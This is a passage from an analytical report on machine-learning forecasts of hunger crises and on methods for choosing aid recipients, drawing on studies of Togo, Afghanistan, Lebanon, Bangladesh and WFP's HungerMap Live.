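Machefer and colleagues split their training and test data by date. A random split would put the same district's April record in one set and its May record in the other, and the model would score well simply by matching them. They trained on the earliest months, tested on the next four, added those four to the training data, and repeated this through the series. Within each training period, they held back further four-month blocks to choose the model's settings and features, so the test months did not affect those choices.

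They reported several scores. Two of them, F1 and PR-AUC, use both precision and recall (the share of areas in crisis that the model flags). At the level of areas, inclusion error is 1 minus precision and exclusion error is 1 minus recall. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). PR-AUC requires no fixed cutoff. It is the average precision as the cutoff for predicted probability falls and recall rises from 0 to 100 percent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none), so lower is better.

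With IPC labels, the models beat the no-skill PR-AUC by 15 to 50 percentage points. But no skill means ranking areas at random, which no agency would do. The realistic alternative is to assume that each area will stay in the phase it was last assigned. Machefer and colleagues made this comparison too, and reported it separately for areas whose crisis status changed at least once. The results at three months for those areas were:

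| Labels | Forecast | PR-AUC | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC | TabPFN | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| IPC | HistXGBoost | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| IPC | No change | 0.53 (no skill) | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| FEWS NET | TabPFN | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| FEWS NET | HistXGBoost | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| FEWS NET | No change | 0.39 (no skill) | 0.74 | 0.20 |

The models' F1 scores are 3 to 5 points higher than the no-change forecast's with IPC labels and 2 points lower with FEWS NET labels. Their Brier scores are better, but Machefer and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the models, because the no-change forecast can only assign probabilities of 0 or 100 percent. The no-change forecast is right about 80 percent of the time in the FEWS NET areas. Assigning its predictions a probability of 80 percent instead of 100 would lower its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² =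 0.16, which is slightly better than HistXGBoost's score and close to TabPFN's. With IPC labels, the same adjustment would lower its score from 0.26 to 0.19, still slightly worse than both models' scores.

A no-change forecast can score well and still be a poor warning system. Imagine 100 districts, 40 of them in crisis. Three months later, 36 of the 40 are still in crisis, 4 have recovered and 4 others have entered crisis. The no-change forecast has precision, recall and F1 of 90 percent, but it misses all 4 new crises. An agency should therefore ask for a model's results on new crises alone, since last season's map already shows which districts were in crisis.

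### Areas without past classifications

Where assessments have stopped, the last known phase may be years old or missing. Machefer and colleagues simulated this by retraining their models without the last phase. F1 fell by up to 20 points for some models, but no score fell by more than 7 points for HistXGBoost and TabPFN, which were trained on the larger dataset with gaps. Conflict, prices, weather and the other features evidently carry much of the same information as the last phase.

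This test is a little easier than estimating need in a district that has never been assessed. The models no longer had the last phase as a feature, but their training data still included earlier labels from many of the same districts. To test the harder case, a team has to hold out whole districts as well as later months.

Kopp, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring*, did hold out whole regions, in Nigeria and Chad. Their outcome was the share of households with insufficient food consumption, which WFP calculates from how often a household ate different kinds of food in the past week. They proposed a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which places and weeks close to each other tend to have similar values. For region i in week j, with a share p of households eating too little, the model is:

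log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + βx + space(i) + time(j) + spacetime(i, j) + u(i) + error

Here x is the outside data, such as rainfall, conflict and inflation. The space term captures lasting differences between parts of the country, the time term captures the national trend, and the combined term lets the trend differ from place to place. The last region term, u(i), captures features of a region that its neighbours do not share. In the space term, the correlation between two regions a distance d apart is exp(−d/ρ), where ρ is estimated from the data. If ρ were 200 kilometres, the correlation would be 0.61 for regions 100 kilometres apart and 0.14 for regions 400 kilometres apart.

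In Nigeria, this model was off by an average of 4.2 percentage points in regions left out of its training data, compared with 5.0 for XGBoost, the kind of boosted trees that WFP uses. Without the outside data on rainfall and conflict, its error rose to 6.9 points. In Chad, the outside data made no real difference (the error was 4.7 points with them and 4.6 without), and a simple neural network did about as well. The same data can therefore improve estimates considerably in one country but hardly at all in another, and a team can find out whether they help only by testing the model on held-out regions in the country where it plans to work.

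### Why PR-AUC follows the frequency of crisis

Precision is hard to compare across countries because it depends on how common crises are. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of the districts in crisis and 10 percent of the others. Among 1,000 districts with 500 in crisis, it flags 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of 89 percent. If only 50 are in crisis, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, and precision drops to 30 percent, even though the model separates the two groups equally well.

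Machefer and colleagues found this pattern across countries, with a rank correlation above 0.92 between a country's PR-AUC and its share of crises when they used IPC labels. More data did not help, as Nigeria had a PR-AUC of 0.429 despite having over 11,000 test observations. Afghanistan scored 0.963 with IPC labels and 0.404 with FEWS NET labels, largely because the IPC series begins in 2017, when crises were frequent, while the FEWS NET series goes back to 2011.

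Two more columns help interpret the HistXGBoost scores. One shows PR-AUC minus the no-skill value. The other shows the Brier score, p × (1 − p), of a constant forecast that assigns every area the country's average crisis rate p.

| Country and labels | Share in crisis | PR-AUC | Gain over no skill | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, IPC | 90.7% | 0.963 | 6 points | 0.087 | 0.084 |
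| Afghanistan, FEWS NET | 29.3% | 0.404 | 11 points | 0.290 | 0.207 |
| Nigeria, IPC | 9.2% | 0.429 | 34 points | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| Nigeria, FEWS NET | 6.5% | 0.691 | 63 points | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Kenya, FEWS NET | 9.1% | 0.807 | 72 points | 0.037 | 0.083 |

Nigeria's score of 0.429 is a much larger gain over random ranking than Afghanistan's 0.963. Nine in ten areas in Afghanistan are in crisis, so random ranking would score almost as high there. Kenya's result shows that a model can still perform well where the crisis rate is low.

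Machefer and colleagues attribute Afghanistan's low FEWS NET score to the frequency of crisis, not a failure of the model. The Brier scores count against this explanation. The model scored 0.290, clearly worse than a constant forecast that gave every Afghan district the average 29.3 percent chance of crisis. Nobody knew that average in advance, but the margin is wide. An agency working in Afghanistan should not rely on the pooled result for all countries, which looks excellent at 0.876.

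### Emergencies and sudden deterioration

The other two outcomes failed largely because they were rare. In a typical test period, 2 percent of the areas with FEWS NET labels and 4 percent of those with IPC labels were in Phase 4 or worse. For FEWS NET that is about 45 of 2,273 records, many of them probably from neighbouring districts in the same disaster. A forecast that never predicted an emergency would be right for 98 percent of these records. Escalations were about as rare, at 3 to 5 percent. Machefer and colleagues judged predictions of both outcomes too unreliable to pursue and limited the rest of their analysis to Phase 3 or worse.

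This seriously limits the usefulness of such models, because agencies concentrate on Phase 4 and above as budgets shrink, and early action depends on spotting places about to get worse. Machefer and colleagues suggest penalising missed cases more heavily in training, creating synthetic examples of rare events, and fitting separate models for countries with different crisis rates. These methods may help, but they cannot add much information about emergencies missing from the records.

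Need is even harder to estimate after a new kind of shock. According to VoxDev's *Reading between the lines*, forecasts issued a few months before the COVID-19 lockdowns of early 2020 considerably underestimated the food crisis that followed in East Africa. The article describes a system that looks for early signs in news reports, which can mention a border closure or a shortage before it shows up in price data.

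### The best predictors are not the strongest causes

When a model forecasts a crisis, people tend to ask what to do about it, and the model's most important features look like an answer. Machefer and colleagues measured importance with SHAP values, which divide the difference between each prediction and the average prediction among the features. They separately estimated how much a sudden shock in each feature raised the chance of crisis three months later.

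The study estimated the average effect of a shock, Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is an area's outcome with the shock and Y(0) is its outcome in the same month without it. Only one of these can be observed. The study defined a shock as a month at least one standard deviation worse than the area's average, and compared such months with the others. One model predicted the outcome with and without a shock, and a second predicted how likely the shock was. The method uses the second model to correct the first model's errors, so the estimate holds if either model is right, provided the adjustment covers everything that influences both the shock and the outcome. The analysis of prices, for example, adjusted for conflict, weather and economic growth.

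Effects in this table are percentage points added to the probability of crisis. An importance of 1 is roughly average for a feature.

| Feature | Importance | Effect, IPC labels | Effect, FEWS NET labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-price level | 2.71 | 0.4 (not significant) | No estimate possible |
| Rainfall deficit | 1.63 | 1.9 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Food-price spike | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.3 (not significant) |
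| Soil-moisture deficit | 0.41 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Conflict events (ACLED) | 0.35 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Conflict events (UCDP) | 0.16 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The food-price level was the best predictor but had no detectable effect. Conflict events were among the weakest predictors, but UCDP events had the largest effect of any feature with IPC labels. The results differ because prediction can use lasting differences between districts, while estimating an effect depends on changes within them. Suppose food is always expensive in one district, which is always in crisis, and always cheap in another, which never is. A model can use the price level to distinguish the two districts perfectly, but because neither district's price ever changes, the data can't show what a change would do. Bursts of fighting are rare, so they contribute little to the average prediction, even if they do great harm where they occur. The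 model also gets much of its information about long wars from the number of displaced people, so the monthly event counts add less.

A donor could therefore use price levels to decide where to look for hunger, but should not conclude from their importance that subsidising food would prevent a crisis. The result also does not show that prices are harmless, because the confidence interval for the price level with IPC labels runs from −0.5 to 1.4 points, and 89 percent of the observations had no good comparison in the data.

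The conflict estimates held with both sets of labels, but they are modest and somewhat fragile. For UCDP events with IPC labels, an unmeasured factor that raised both the chance of fighting and the chance of crisis by about 40 percent could explain the whole effect. The outcome is also a phase chosen by analysts who know about the fighting, so some of the effect may be on their judgement rather than on hunger. Machefer and colleagues describe weather as the one area where prediction and cause agree, because its strongest predictor, a rainfall deficit, also had a detectable effect. With FEWS NET labels, that effect was not significant, but the effect of dry soil was.

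### HungerMap Live

WFP's HungerMap Live is the best-known system of this kind in daily use. Its main figure, according to WFP, is the share of people with insufficient food consumption. Where WFP runs continuous telephone surveys, the map uses their results. Elsewhere it uses estimates from an XGBoost model trained on past surveys and on conflict, price, economic and weather data. Survey figures can lag behind events. In Nigeria and Chad, as Kopp and colleagues note, each figure pools answers from the previous 90 days, so a sudden drop in food consumption takes weeks to show fully.

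WFP launched the map in January 2020 and released a rebuilt version in April 2026. The new version covers more than 50 countries and adds forecasts, made with Google's support, for 16 countries where hunger is already extreme. WFP's launch announcement gives no accuracy figures for the forecasts.

More is public about the original nowcasts, which WFP's researchers trained on surveys from 78 countries and tested on the most recent surveys. The model explained 81 percent of the variation between areas when it had the previous survey's result and 74 percent when it did not. National undernourishment and income per person explained 66 percent by themselves, so much of what the model explained was differences between countries. In August and September 2021, the researchers compared the estimates with live telephone surveys. About 44 percent of the estimates for insufficient food consumption fell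 within 5 percentage points of the survey result. About 8 percent were below 40 percent, WFP's threshold for "very high", when the survey result was above it. Errors were most common where conditions differed from those in the training data, as they often do in a new emergency.

Kopp and colleagues tested XGBoost more recently and independently, using a version they built themselves rather than WFP's. Its average error of about 5 points is respectable, but its 95 percent intervals contained the survey value only 25 percent of the time in Nigeria and 19 percent in Chad.

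WFP says the map helped it act early in Somalia in 2026. According to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a UN News story, WFP staff used the AI tools to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district north-west of Mogadishu. "We knew it prior," said Simon Renk, who heads WFP's vulnerability analysis in the country. The agency then gave food aid to 48,000 people and help against malnutrition to 3,000 women and children.

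The model may well have helped, but the public record doesn't show that it gave the first warning. FAO and WFP's *Hunger Hotspots* (2026), which had a cutoff date of 5 June, had already identified a risk of famine in Burhakaba. That report relies on IPC data where they exist and on expert consensus. The UN story, from August, doesn't date the model's alert and describes clinics already full of malnourished children. WFP would have to publish its dated forecasts for every Somali district, including those that gave false alarms or missed crises, to show what the model added.

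WFP staff in Somalia use the map to help decide which communities to assist first and whether to send cash or specialised nutrition, but WFP does not treat it as a replacement for assessments on the ground. The larger constraint, which the map cannot change, is that WFP reaches only one in ten Somalis in need. Renk said that better evidence for setting priorities "doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

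### How far to rely on automated forecasts

The University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution* (2026) reports researchers' warning that forecasting famine purely by algorithm could lead to expensive mistakes where there is fighting or where data are poor. The warning comes from a commentary in *Nature Food* by Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026), *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which argues from experience rather than from a new test of any model. Machefer and Meroni, who co-wrote the commentary, also worked on the 80-country study, so the caution comes partly from people who build these systems.

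The commentary's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends machine learning for the data-rich parts of early warning, such as climate models and satellite observation. Where data are irregular, it recommends using AI to gather and organise social and economic information faster, with an analyst reviewing every forecast before release. WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security* adds that parties to a conflict sometimes deliberately alter data, and that automated systems are prone to repeat this misinformation when no analyst checks the reports. It also describes a call for independent auditors to accredit the models.

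The gaps in the 80-country dataset support this division of labour. Rainfall and vegetation series were missing 5 to 25 percent of their values, food prices 32 percent, monthly displacement figures 56 percent and the hunger surveys 83 percent.

There is a reasonable case for automating these estimates. Agencies most need estimates in the places with the worst data, donors are withdrawing the money that pays for analysts, and evidence of an undercount in IPC figures suggests that expert review has its own biases. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an automated famine-warning system that runs continuously, and its commitment to checking every forecast in public is worth copying. But Pedersen set the initial weights by judgement, and describes accurate probabilities as a design goal that the system has not yet demonstrated. Until such a system has a record through several crises, an agency has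 more reason to use its forecasts to decide where to send an assessment team than to decide where to send food.

### Damage seen from satellites

For shelter, the nearest counterpart to a hunger forecast is a damage map. An analyst or a model compares satellite images from before and after a bombardment, earthquake or storm and marks each building as intact, damaged or destroyed. This can be done in places that surveyors cannot enter. Normally, the analyst or model first finds the outlines of the buildings and then judges the condition of each one. WorldPop notes that AI is already used to find building outlines in conflict-prone areas.

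The second step often transfers badly, since training a model on timber houses flattened by a hurricane does little to prepare it for classifying concrete buildings hit by shells. Building materials, camera angle, shadows and dust all change between disasters. Accuracy measured on other streets of the same city is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in a new city, and no single accuracy figure applies everywhere.

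A model can perform worse in a new city and still give a nearly correct total. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are destroyed. In the cities used for training, the model finds 90 percent of destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. At those rates, it would flag 1,080 buildings here. But suppose it finds only 60 percent of the destroyed buildings in this city and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It then flags 600 destroyed buildings and 450 intact ones, or 1,050 in all. This total is closer to the truth, but the model has missed 400 destroyed buildings, and 43 percent of those it flagged are intact. Repair teams sent to the flagged addresses would notice the errors at once, but a planner who needs only the city's total might never notice them. People can check for such errors by labeling a random sample of buildings in the new city, from the ground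 if possible, including buildings the model marked as intact.

Even a perfect damage map does not show how many people need shelter or where they need it. An image taken from above can show a collapsed roof but not a burnt-out interior, a cracked wall under a sound roof, or a building without water or power. Cloud and smoke can hide a city from ordinary cameras for days. Images also cannot show how many people lived in a building, whether they left before it fell, or where they are now. If 50 families from destroyed houses have moved in with relatives across town, they need shelter in a neighbourhood where the map shows no damage.

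## Ranking households with indirect data

Once an agency has chosen a district, it usually has money for only some of the households there, so it must rank them. The most direct way to measure a household's poverty is to ask about everything it eats and buys, which takes two or three hours, according to *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken, 2024). Agencies cannot do this for every household, so they interview a sample and use cheaper information to estimate how poor the others are.

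### How a household model is built

The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme (WFP) have used such a model since 2016 to choose which Syrian refugees in Lebanon receive aid. In *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, Altındağ, O’Connell and colleagues (2020) describe how they built a 2018 version for a programme worth more than $380 million a year.

The study began with a survey of 4,364 refugee households that recorded what each one spent. It measured poverty by monthly spending per person, as the agencies already did. A household that spent less than $87 per person a month, the Lebanese government's estimate of subsistence, counted as severely vulnerable.

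Each surveyed household was linked to its entry in UNHCR's registry, which holds the age, sex, education, former occupation and district of every refugee known to the agency. The predictors came only from the registry, even where the survey had a more complete answer, because the agencies have only registry data for households that were not surveyed.

Training the model means finding the weights (β) that best predict spending in the sample from the registry's features (x):

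log(spending per person) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + error

The researchers used the lasso, a form of regression that minimises the squared errors while capping the total size of the weights. The cap pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero, so the model is less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

In an invented version with two features, the log of spending per person is 5.0, minus 0.1 for each household member, plus 0.3 if the head of household finished secondary school. A family of six whose head did not finish school scores 4.4, or about $81 per person. A family of three whose head did finish scores 5.0, or about $148. An agency applies the formula to every household in the registry, sorts them from poorest to least poor and gives aid in that order until the money runs out.

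Missing data and existing aid both complicate the ranking. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) notes that work on such formulas rarely discusses missing data properly. In Lebanon, the researchers made "unknown" a separate category so that every household would get a score. Families who already receive cash also spend more because of it, so a model that ignored this aid would rank them as better off and cut it. The researchers included current aid as a feature in training, then set its weight to zero when scoring families for the next round.

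A proxy means test follows the same steps, except that the agency visits every household to record features such as roofing, rooms and livestock. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). More flexible algorithms often improve targeting only modestly, as *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) points out. In Lebanon, for example, replacing the lasso with an average of many decision trees lowered exclusion error from 26.7 to 23.1 percent but raised inclusion error from 30.9 to 39.1 percent.

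### Four sources of data

| Method | Data needed | Speed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | Spending survey of a sample, plus a short visit to every household | Months or years | Visits are expensive, people can hide assets, and answers go out of date |
| Phone records | Survey of a sample of subscribers, plus operators' records | Weeks, once operators agree | Misses people without phones, uses private data, and gives decisions that are hard to explain |
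| Refugee registry | Spending survey of a sample, plus existing records | About two months for Lebanon's yearly update | Misses unregistered people and says little about living conditions |
| Community ranking | A meeting in each neighbourhood | Often months | Local elites can steer it, neighbours may not know each other's finances, and ranks in different villages are not comparable |

In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, a preprint about Afghanistan, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) put the median cost of screening a household at $4.00 for a proxy means test and $2.20 for a community ranking. They estimate that screening with phone records costs almost nothing per extra household. The phone estimate assumes that nobody has to ask each household for consent. Asking in person would bring the cost close to that of a proxy means test.

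### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo's government launched Novissi in April 2020 to pay people whom COVID-19 lockdowns had put out of work. People registered by phone and received about $20 a month through mobile money. The government had no register of poor households, and the last census, in 2011, had not collected data on wealth. The government therefore began with the voter roll, which listed occupations. It paid about 510,000 people in the first phase, which focused on informal workers around the capital, Lomé.

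For the second phase, the government and GiveDirectly, an NGO that sends cash to poor people, wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons. They had money for 29 percent of those who registered. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) designed and evaluated the method for choosing recipients in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They first ranked the cantons using wealth estimates from satellite images. Then they surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in September 2020 and obtained records from Togo's two mobile operators.

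The researchers used these records to calculate around a thousand features per subscriber, such as night-time calls, number of contacts, mobile-money balances and the places people called from. A phone interview was too short to measure spending, so they estimated each respondent's poverty with a proxy means test based on an earlier national survey. They then trained boosted trees to predict that estimate from the phone features and used the model to score every subscriber.

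The researchers tested the method in two settings. One was the rural programme itself, with the proxy means test as the measure of true poverty. The other was a hypothetical national programme, for which a 2018–2019 household survey supplied actual consumption. In both, each method had to pick the poorest 29 percent, so exclusion and inclusion errors were equal:

| Method | Error, rural programme | Error, national simulation |
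|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons (smaller areas) | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Asset index* | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard* | No data | 40% |
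| Proxy means test* | Served as the benchmark | 37% |

*Would have required a full social registry, which Togo did not have.

The study reports its best-known results as relative changes. Phone records reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with geographic targeting. In the rural programme, the error rate fell from 67 percent with targeting by canton to 53 percent with phone records, a relative reduction of 21 percent but a drop of 14 percentage points. In the national simulation, it fell from 52 to 50 percent, a relative reduction of 4 percent. Errors with phone records were 9 to 35 percent higher than with methods that need a full registry, at 50 percent compared with 46 for the asset index and 37 for the proxy means test. The 37 percent understates the proxy means test's error, because the researchers calibrated and tested it on the same survey.

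The phone method was therefore the best option available for the rural programme, but it selected only 47 of every 100 of the poorest people, compared with 30 for a lottery. The original rule of paying informal workers did worse than a lottery, although it was meant to replace lost earnings rather than to find the poorest.

Many people never registered, so the algorithm never considered them. About 40 percent of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. The algorithm selected 61 percent of the poor people who had a voter card and managed to register. If poor voters registered at the same rate as everyone else, about 18 percent of them would have been paid (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61). Better advertising or an easier registration menu might have reached more of them than a better model would have.

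Aiken and colleagues also checked whether the method treated groups differently. For each household head, they calculated the rank residual, (predicted rank − true rank)/N, to see whether the model ranked a group too high or too low. They also compared the share of each group selected with the share who were truly poor, across gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. The phone method was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and differences between ethnic groups were small. Every method produced some gaps between groups, and geographic targeting produced the largest.

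That audit covered only households with a phone number that matched the operators' records. In rural Togo, 33 percent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of men, and nobody without access to one could be paid. So the programme may exclude women more often than men even if the algorithm is fair to the women it scores.

### Ultra-poor families in Afghanistan

In the Afghan government's Targeting the Ultra-Poor programme, villagers met to rank households by wealth, and staff then visited those ranked as extremely poor. A family qualified if it met at least three of six conditions, such as having no adult man who earned an income or owning no productive assets. *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the Afghan study, tested how well other data would identify the same families.

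One study matched survey answers to phone records for 535 households in poor villages of Balkh province, Afghanistan, 27 percent of which were ultra-poor. When each method was used to select 27 percent of the households, the selection included 42 percent of the ultra-poor using phone records, 45 percent using measured consumption and 49 percent using an asset index. Random selection would include 27 percent on average. The standard deviation of each figure is about 4 points, so the order of the three methods is uncertain. Combining all three raised the share to 55 percent, largely because they tended to misclassify different households.

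These results are worse in a more realistic population. The survey oversampled ultra-poor families, who made up only 6 percent of the villages' households. After the researchers added households without phones and reweighted the sample to match the villages, the asset index identified 10 percent of the ultra-poor, phone records 11 or 12 percent and consumption 15 percent, compared with 5 percent for random selection.

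The phone method's accuracy also depended on how it ranked households without phones. AUC, a measure of ranking quality, is the chance that a method ranks a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random other household, so guessing scores 0.5. The phone method scored 0.68 when households without phones were ranked first for aid and 0.51 when they were ranked last. Ranking them first worked better because they were poorer on average, but people who knew about the rule could hide their phones.

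### Syrian refugees in Lebanon

Altındağ and colleagues tested whether registry data could replace a visit to every family in the refugee programme. Their registry model had an exclusion error of 26.7 percent and an inclusion error of 30.9 percent. A simulated proxy means test using data on housing and assets had errors of 24.3 and 28.6 percent, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap, and an accuracy gain of about two percentage points is small relative to the cost of visiting every family.

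The researchers also ran a blind test, which few such studies do. After they had finalised the model, survey teams interviewed 521 households from outside the original sample, and the model's errors were similar. This is good evidence that the model had not merely memorised its training data.

The error was far lower in Lebanon (27 percent) than in Togo (53 percent), but the task in Lebanon was easier. About half of the refugee households there spent less than $87 per person, so choosing half of all the refugee households at random would miss only half of the poor, while a random choice in Togo missed 70 percent. The poorest tenth of refugee households would also have received only 15.3 percent of the aid under the model, instead of the 20 percent they would have received under a perfect ranking.

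The errors also apply only to people in the registry. The study reports more than 1.5 million refugees in Lebanon and about 976,000 registered Syrians, so up to a third of refugees may have had no score.

### How the benchmark decides which method looks accurate

Togo's national simulation used consumption as the measure of true poverty, so ranking people by consumption would have had no errors by definition. In Afghanistan, the benchmark was the programme's own list of ultra-poor families, and selecting families by measured consumption missed 55 percent of them. The results differ because the Afghanistan study tested consumption as a selection method instead of using it as the benchmark.

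The Afghan benchmark also favours community ranking. Staff could classify a family as ultra-poor only if its village had already ranked it as extremely poor, so a test against that list could never reveal ultra-poor families that the village meetings had missed. Assets and consumption had a correlation of only 0.37 in the Afghan survey. Assets reflect what a family has built up over years and consumption reflects what it can afford now, so a family can easily be poor by one measure and not the other.

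A benchmark can also favour one of the methods being tested if both use the same information. In rural Togo, the proxy means test that defined poverty used a person's prefecture as an input, which gave an advantage to choosing recipients by prefecture. Choosing by prefecture had an error of 61 percent there, compared with 67 percent for choosing by canton, but cantons did better in the national simulation, where consumption was the benchmark. Aiken and colleagues repeated their analysis with other benchmarks. When the benchmark was a formula designed for rural areas, the asset index looked noticeably better but most other results didn't change, so the advantage of phone records in the rural programme probably isn't just an artefact of the benchmark.

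None of these benchmarks measures how a crisis has affected a family. A taxi driver who lost all his income in a lockdown still has his motorcycle, so an asset formula rates him as well off. Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model on falls in consumption instead, which would require surveys before and after the shock. *A Machine Learning Approach to Targeting Humanitarian Assistance among Forcibly Displaced Populations* (Lyons, Montoya Castano and Soliman, 2023) analyses four years of data on refugees in Lebanon and recommends using other dimensions of poverty alongside spending. An agency can at least test its model against two or three measures to find out which families would be added or dropped.

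### Programmes evaluated in 2025 and 2026

The studies of Togo, Afghanistan and Lebanon appeared between 2020 and 2023 and use data from 2015 to 2020. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, calls the Togo and Afghan results promising for crises in which conventional data are incomplete or out of date. Newer evidence from Bangladesh gives less support for using phone records.

GiveDirectly and the Bangladeshi government ran a programme in 2023 that gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, used it for what they believe is the first direct comparison of proxy means tests, community ranking and phone records. They measured consumption in 5,006 households and checked how many of the poorest 21 percent each method found:

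| Method | Share of the poorest found | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 48% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% | 58% |
| Asset index | 40% | 60% |
| Phone records | 32% | 68% |
| Private ratings by neighbours | 31% | 69% |
| Community meeting | 26% | 74% |
| Poorest areas | 24% | 76% |
| Random choice | 21% | 79% |

The weak result for phone records in Bangladesh may be partly due to location. In Togo, most of the phone model's predictive power came from where people made their calls. That information was much less useful in the Bangladeshi programme, which covered three neighbouring sub-districts where choosing households by area was barely better than a lottery. Households without phones were also no poorer than the rest, so putting them first, as in Afghanistan, would not have helped.

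The community meetings may have identified poor households better than their score indicates. Organisers asked people to name the households with the lowest socio-economic status rather than the lowest consumption, and those attending were more likely to choose widows and widowers. The meetings also took place eight months after the consumption survey, by which time some families' circumstances had probably changed. But the choices matched families' own views of their wealth only slightly better than they matched consumption, so a broader idea of poverty does not explain most of the gap.

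In 2024, funding cuts in Lebanon forced WFP to decide whom to stop helping. It planned to reduce food aid for poor Lebanese families from 58,501 households to 25,160. To evaluate the reduction, Baliki, Cruz and colleagues (*Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, 2026) randomly divided the households into four groups and used a different method in each to decide who would keep receiving food. Three methods were proxy means tests, and the fourth gave points for belonging to categories that WFP considered vulnerable.

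The four methods gave conflicting results on whether aid should continue for 61 percent of households, so whether those families kept their food aid depended on which group they had been placed in. If four independent lotteries each kept 43 percent of households, their results would differ for 86 percent. The methods therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but far less often than a family that lost its aid might expect from a technical procedure.

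Random assignment let the researchers compare how families in each group fared, including what they ate and how worried they were, instead of scoring each method against a single benchmark. WFP's summary by Dunsch, also titled *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, reports that combining methods selected more vulnerable households. This fits the Afghan result, where the combined method did best.

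### When aid for everyone does better

Ranking households achieves little if nearly all of them are in need. In the phone survey for rural Togo, 76 percent of respondents were below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, but the programme could pay only 29 percent of registrants. In the Afghan villages, 62 percent of the families not classed as ultra-poor were still below the national poverty line. In such places, even an accurate model leaves out many poor families.

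Scores are also less reliable when households are similar to one another. The Togolese proxy means test explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationally, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17 percent of the variation in those areas. Altındağ and colleagues note that refugees have often lost the assets that would distinguish them. They also cite a 2004 review by Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott, which found that a quarter of targeted programmes did worse than random allocation.

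Simple rules sometimes do as well as a model. In Togo's national simulation, paying farm workers first had an error of 48 percent, slightly lower than with phone records, but this rule required good data on consumption by occupation. When Aiken and colleagues compared estimated benefit to society instead of error rates, phone records, geographic targeting and the asset index performed about equally well nationally, while phone records were clearly better in the rural programme.

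Those who favour targeting reply that, with a fixed budget, paying everyone leaves less for each person. The rural programme had about $4 million for 154,238 registrants, enough to pay all of them $26 each or 29 percent of them $89 each. An extra dollar also matters more to a poorer person. Aiken and colleagues represented this by summing (y + b)^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) over everyone, where y is a person's consumption, b is the aid received and ρ = 3 sets how much more weight the poor get. On this measure, every targeting method beat equal payments to all, provided that the share of people paid was well chosen.

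That condition matters a great deal. Imagine 100 people, 30 living on $1 a day and 70 on $2, and a budget of $30 a day. With ρ = 3, the formula amounts to minimising the sum of 1/c², where c is a person's consumption after aid:

| Use of the $30 | Sum of 1/c² (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No aid | 47.5 |
| $1 each to exactly the 30 poorest | 25.0 |
| 43 cents each to 70 people, leaving out 3 of the poorest | 30.3 |
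| 30 cents each to all 100 | 31.0 |
| $1 each to 30 people, leaving out 16 of the poorest | 34.8 |

The last row has an exclusion error of 53 percent, the same as the phone model in rural Togo, and does worse than paying everyone equally. A model that chooses 30 people must find at least 21 of the 30 poorest to beat equal payments. But a weak model can still help if the agency uses it only to leave out the people who look best off, as in the third row. When a model is weak, an agency should consider smaller payments to more people before it gives up on targeting.

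The cost of screening also affects which method is best. At $4 per household, a proxy means test of 100,000 households costs $400,000, which is 2 percent of a $20 million programme but 40 percent of a $1 million one. Aiken and colleagues accounted for these costs in Bangladesh and Togo and found that phone records do best when the budget is small relative to the number of households screened. Using budget data from many countries, they estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. Proxy means tests do better when the budget per household is large enough to justify the visits.

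These comparisons leave out the harm caused by delay, which in an emergency can matter more than the factors they include. A family that has run out of food may gain more from a small payment this week than from a large one after months of surveys. Togo's government tried the faster approach in the summer of 2020. Because of a local COVID-19 outbreak, it made every registered voter in the canton of Soudou eligible and paid about 5,800 people without ranking anyone.

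## Measuring and reporting uncertainty

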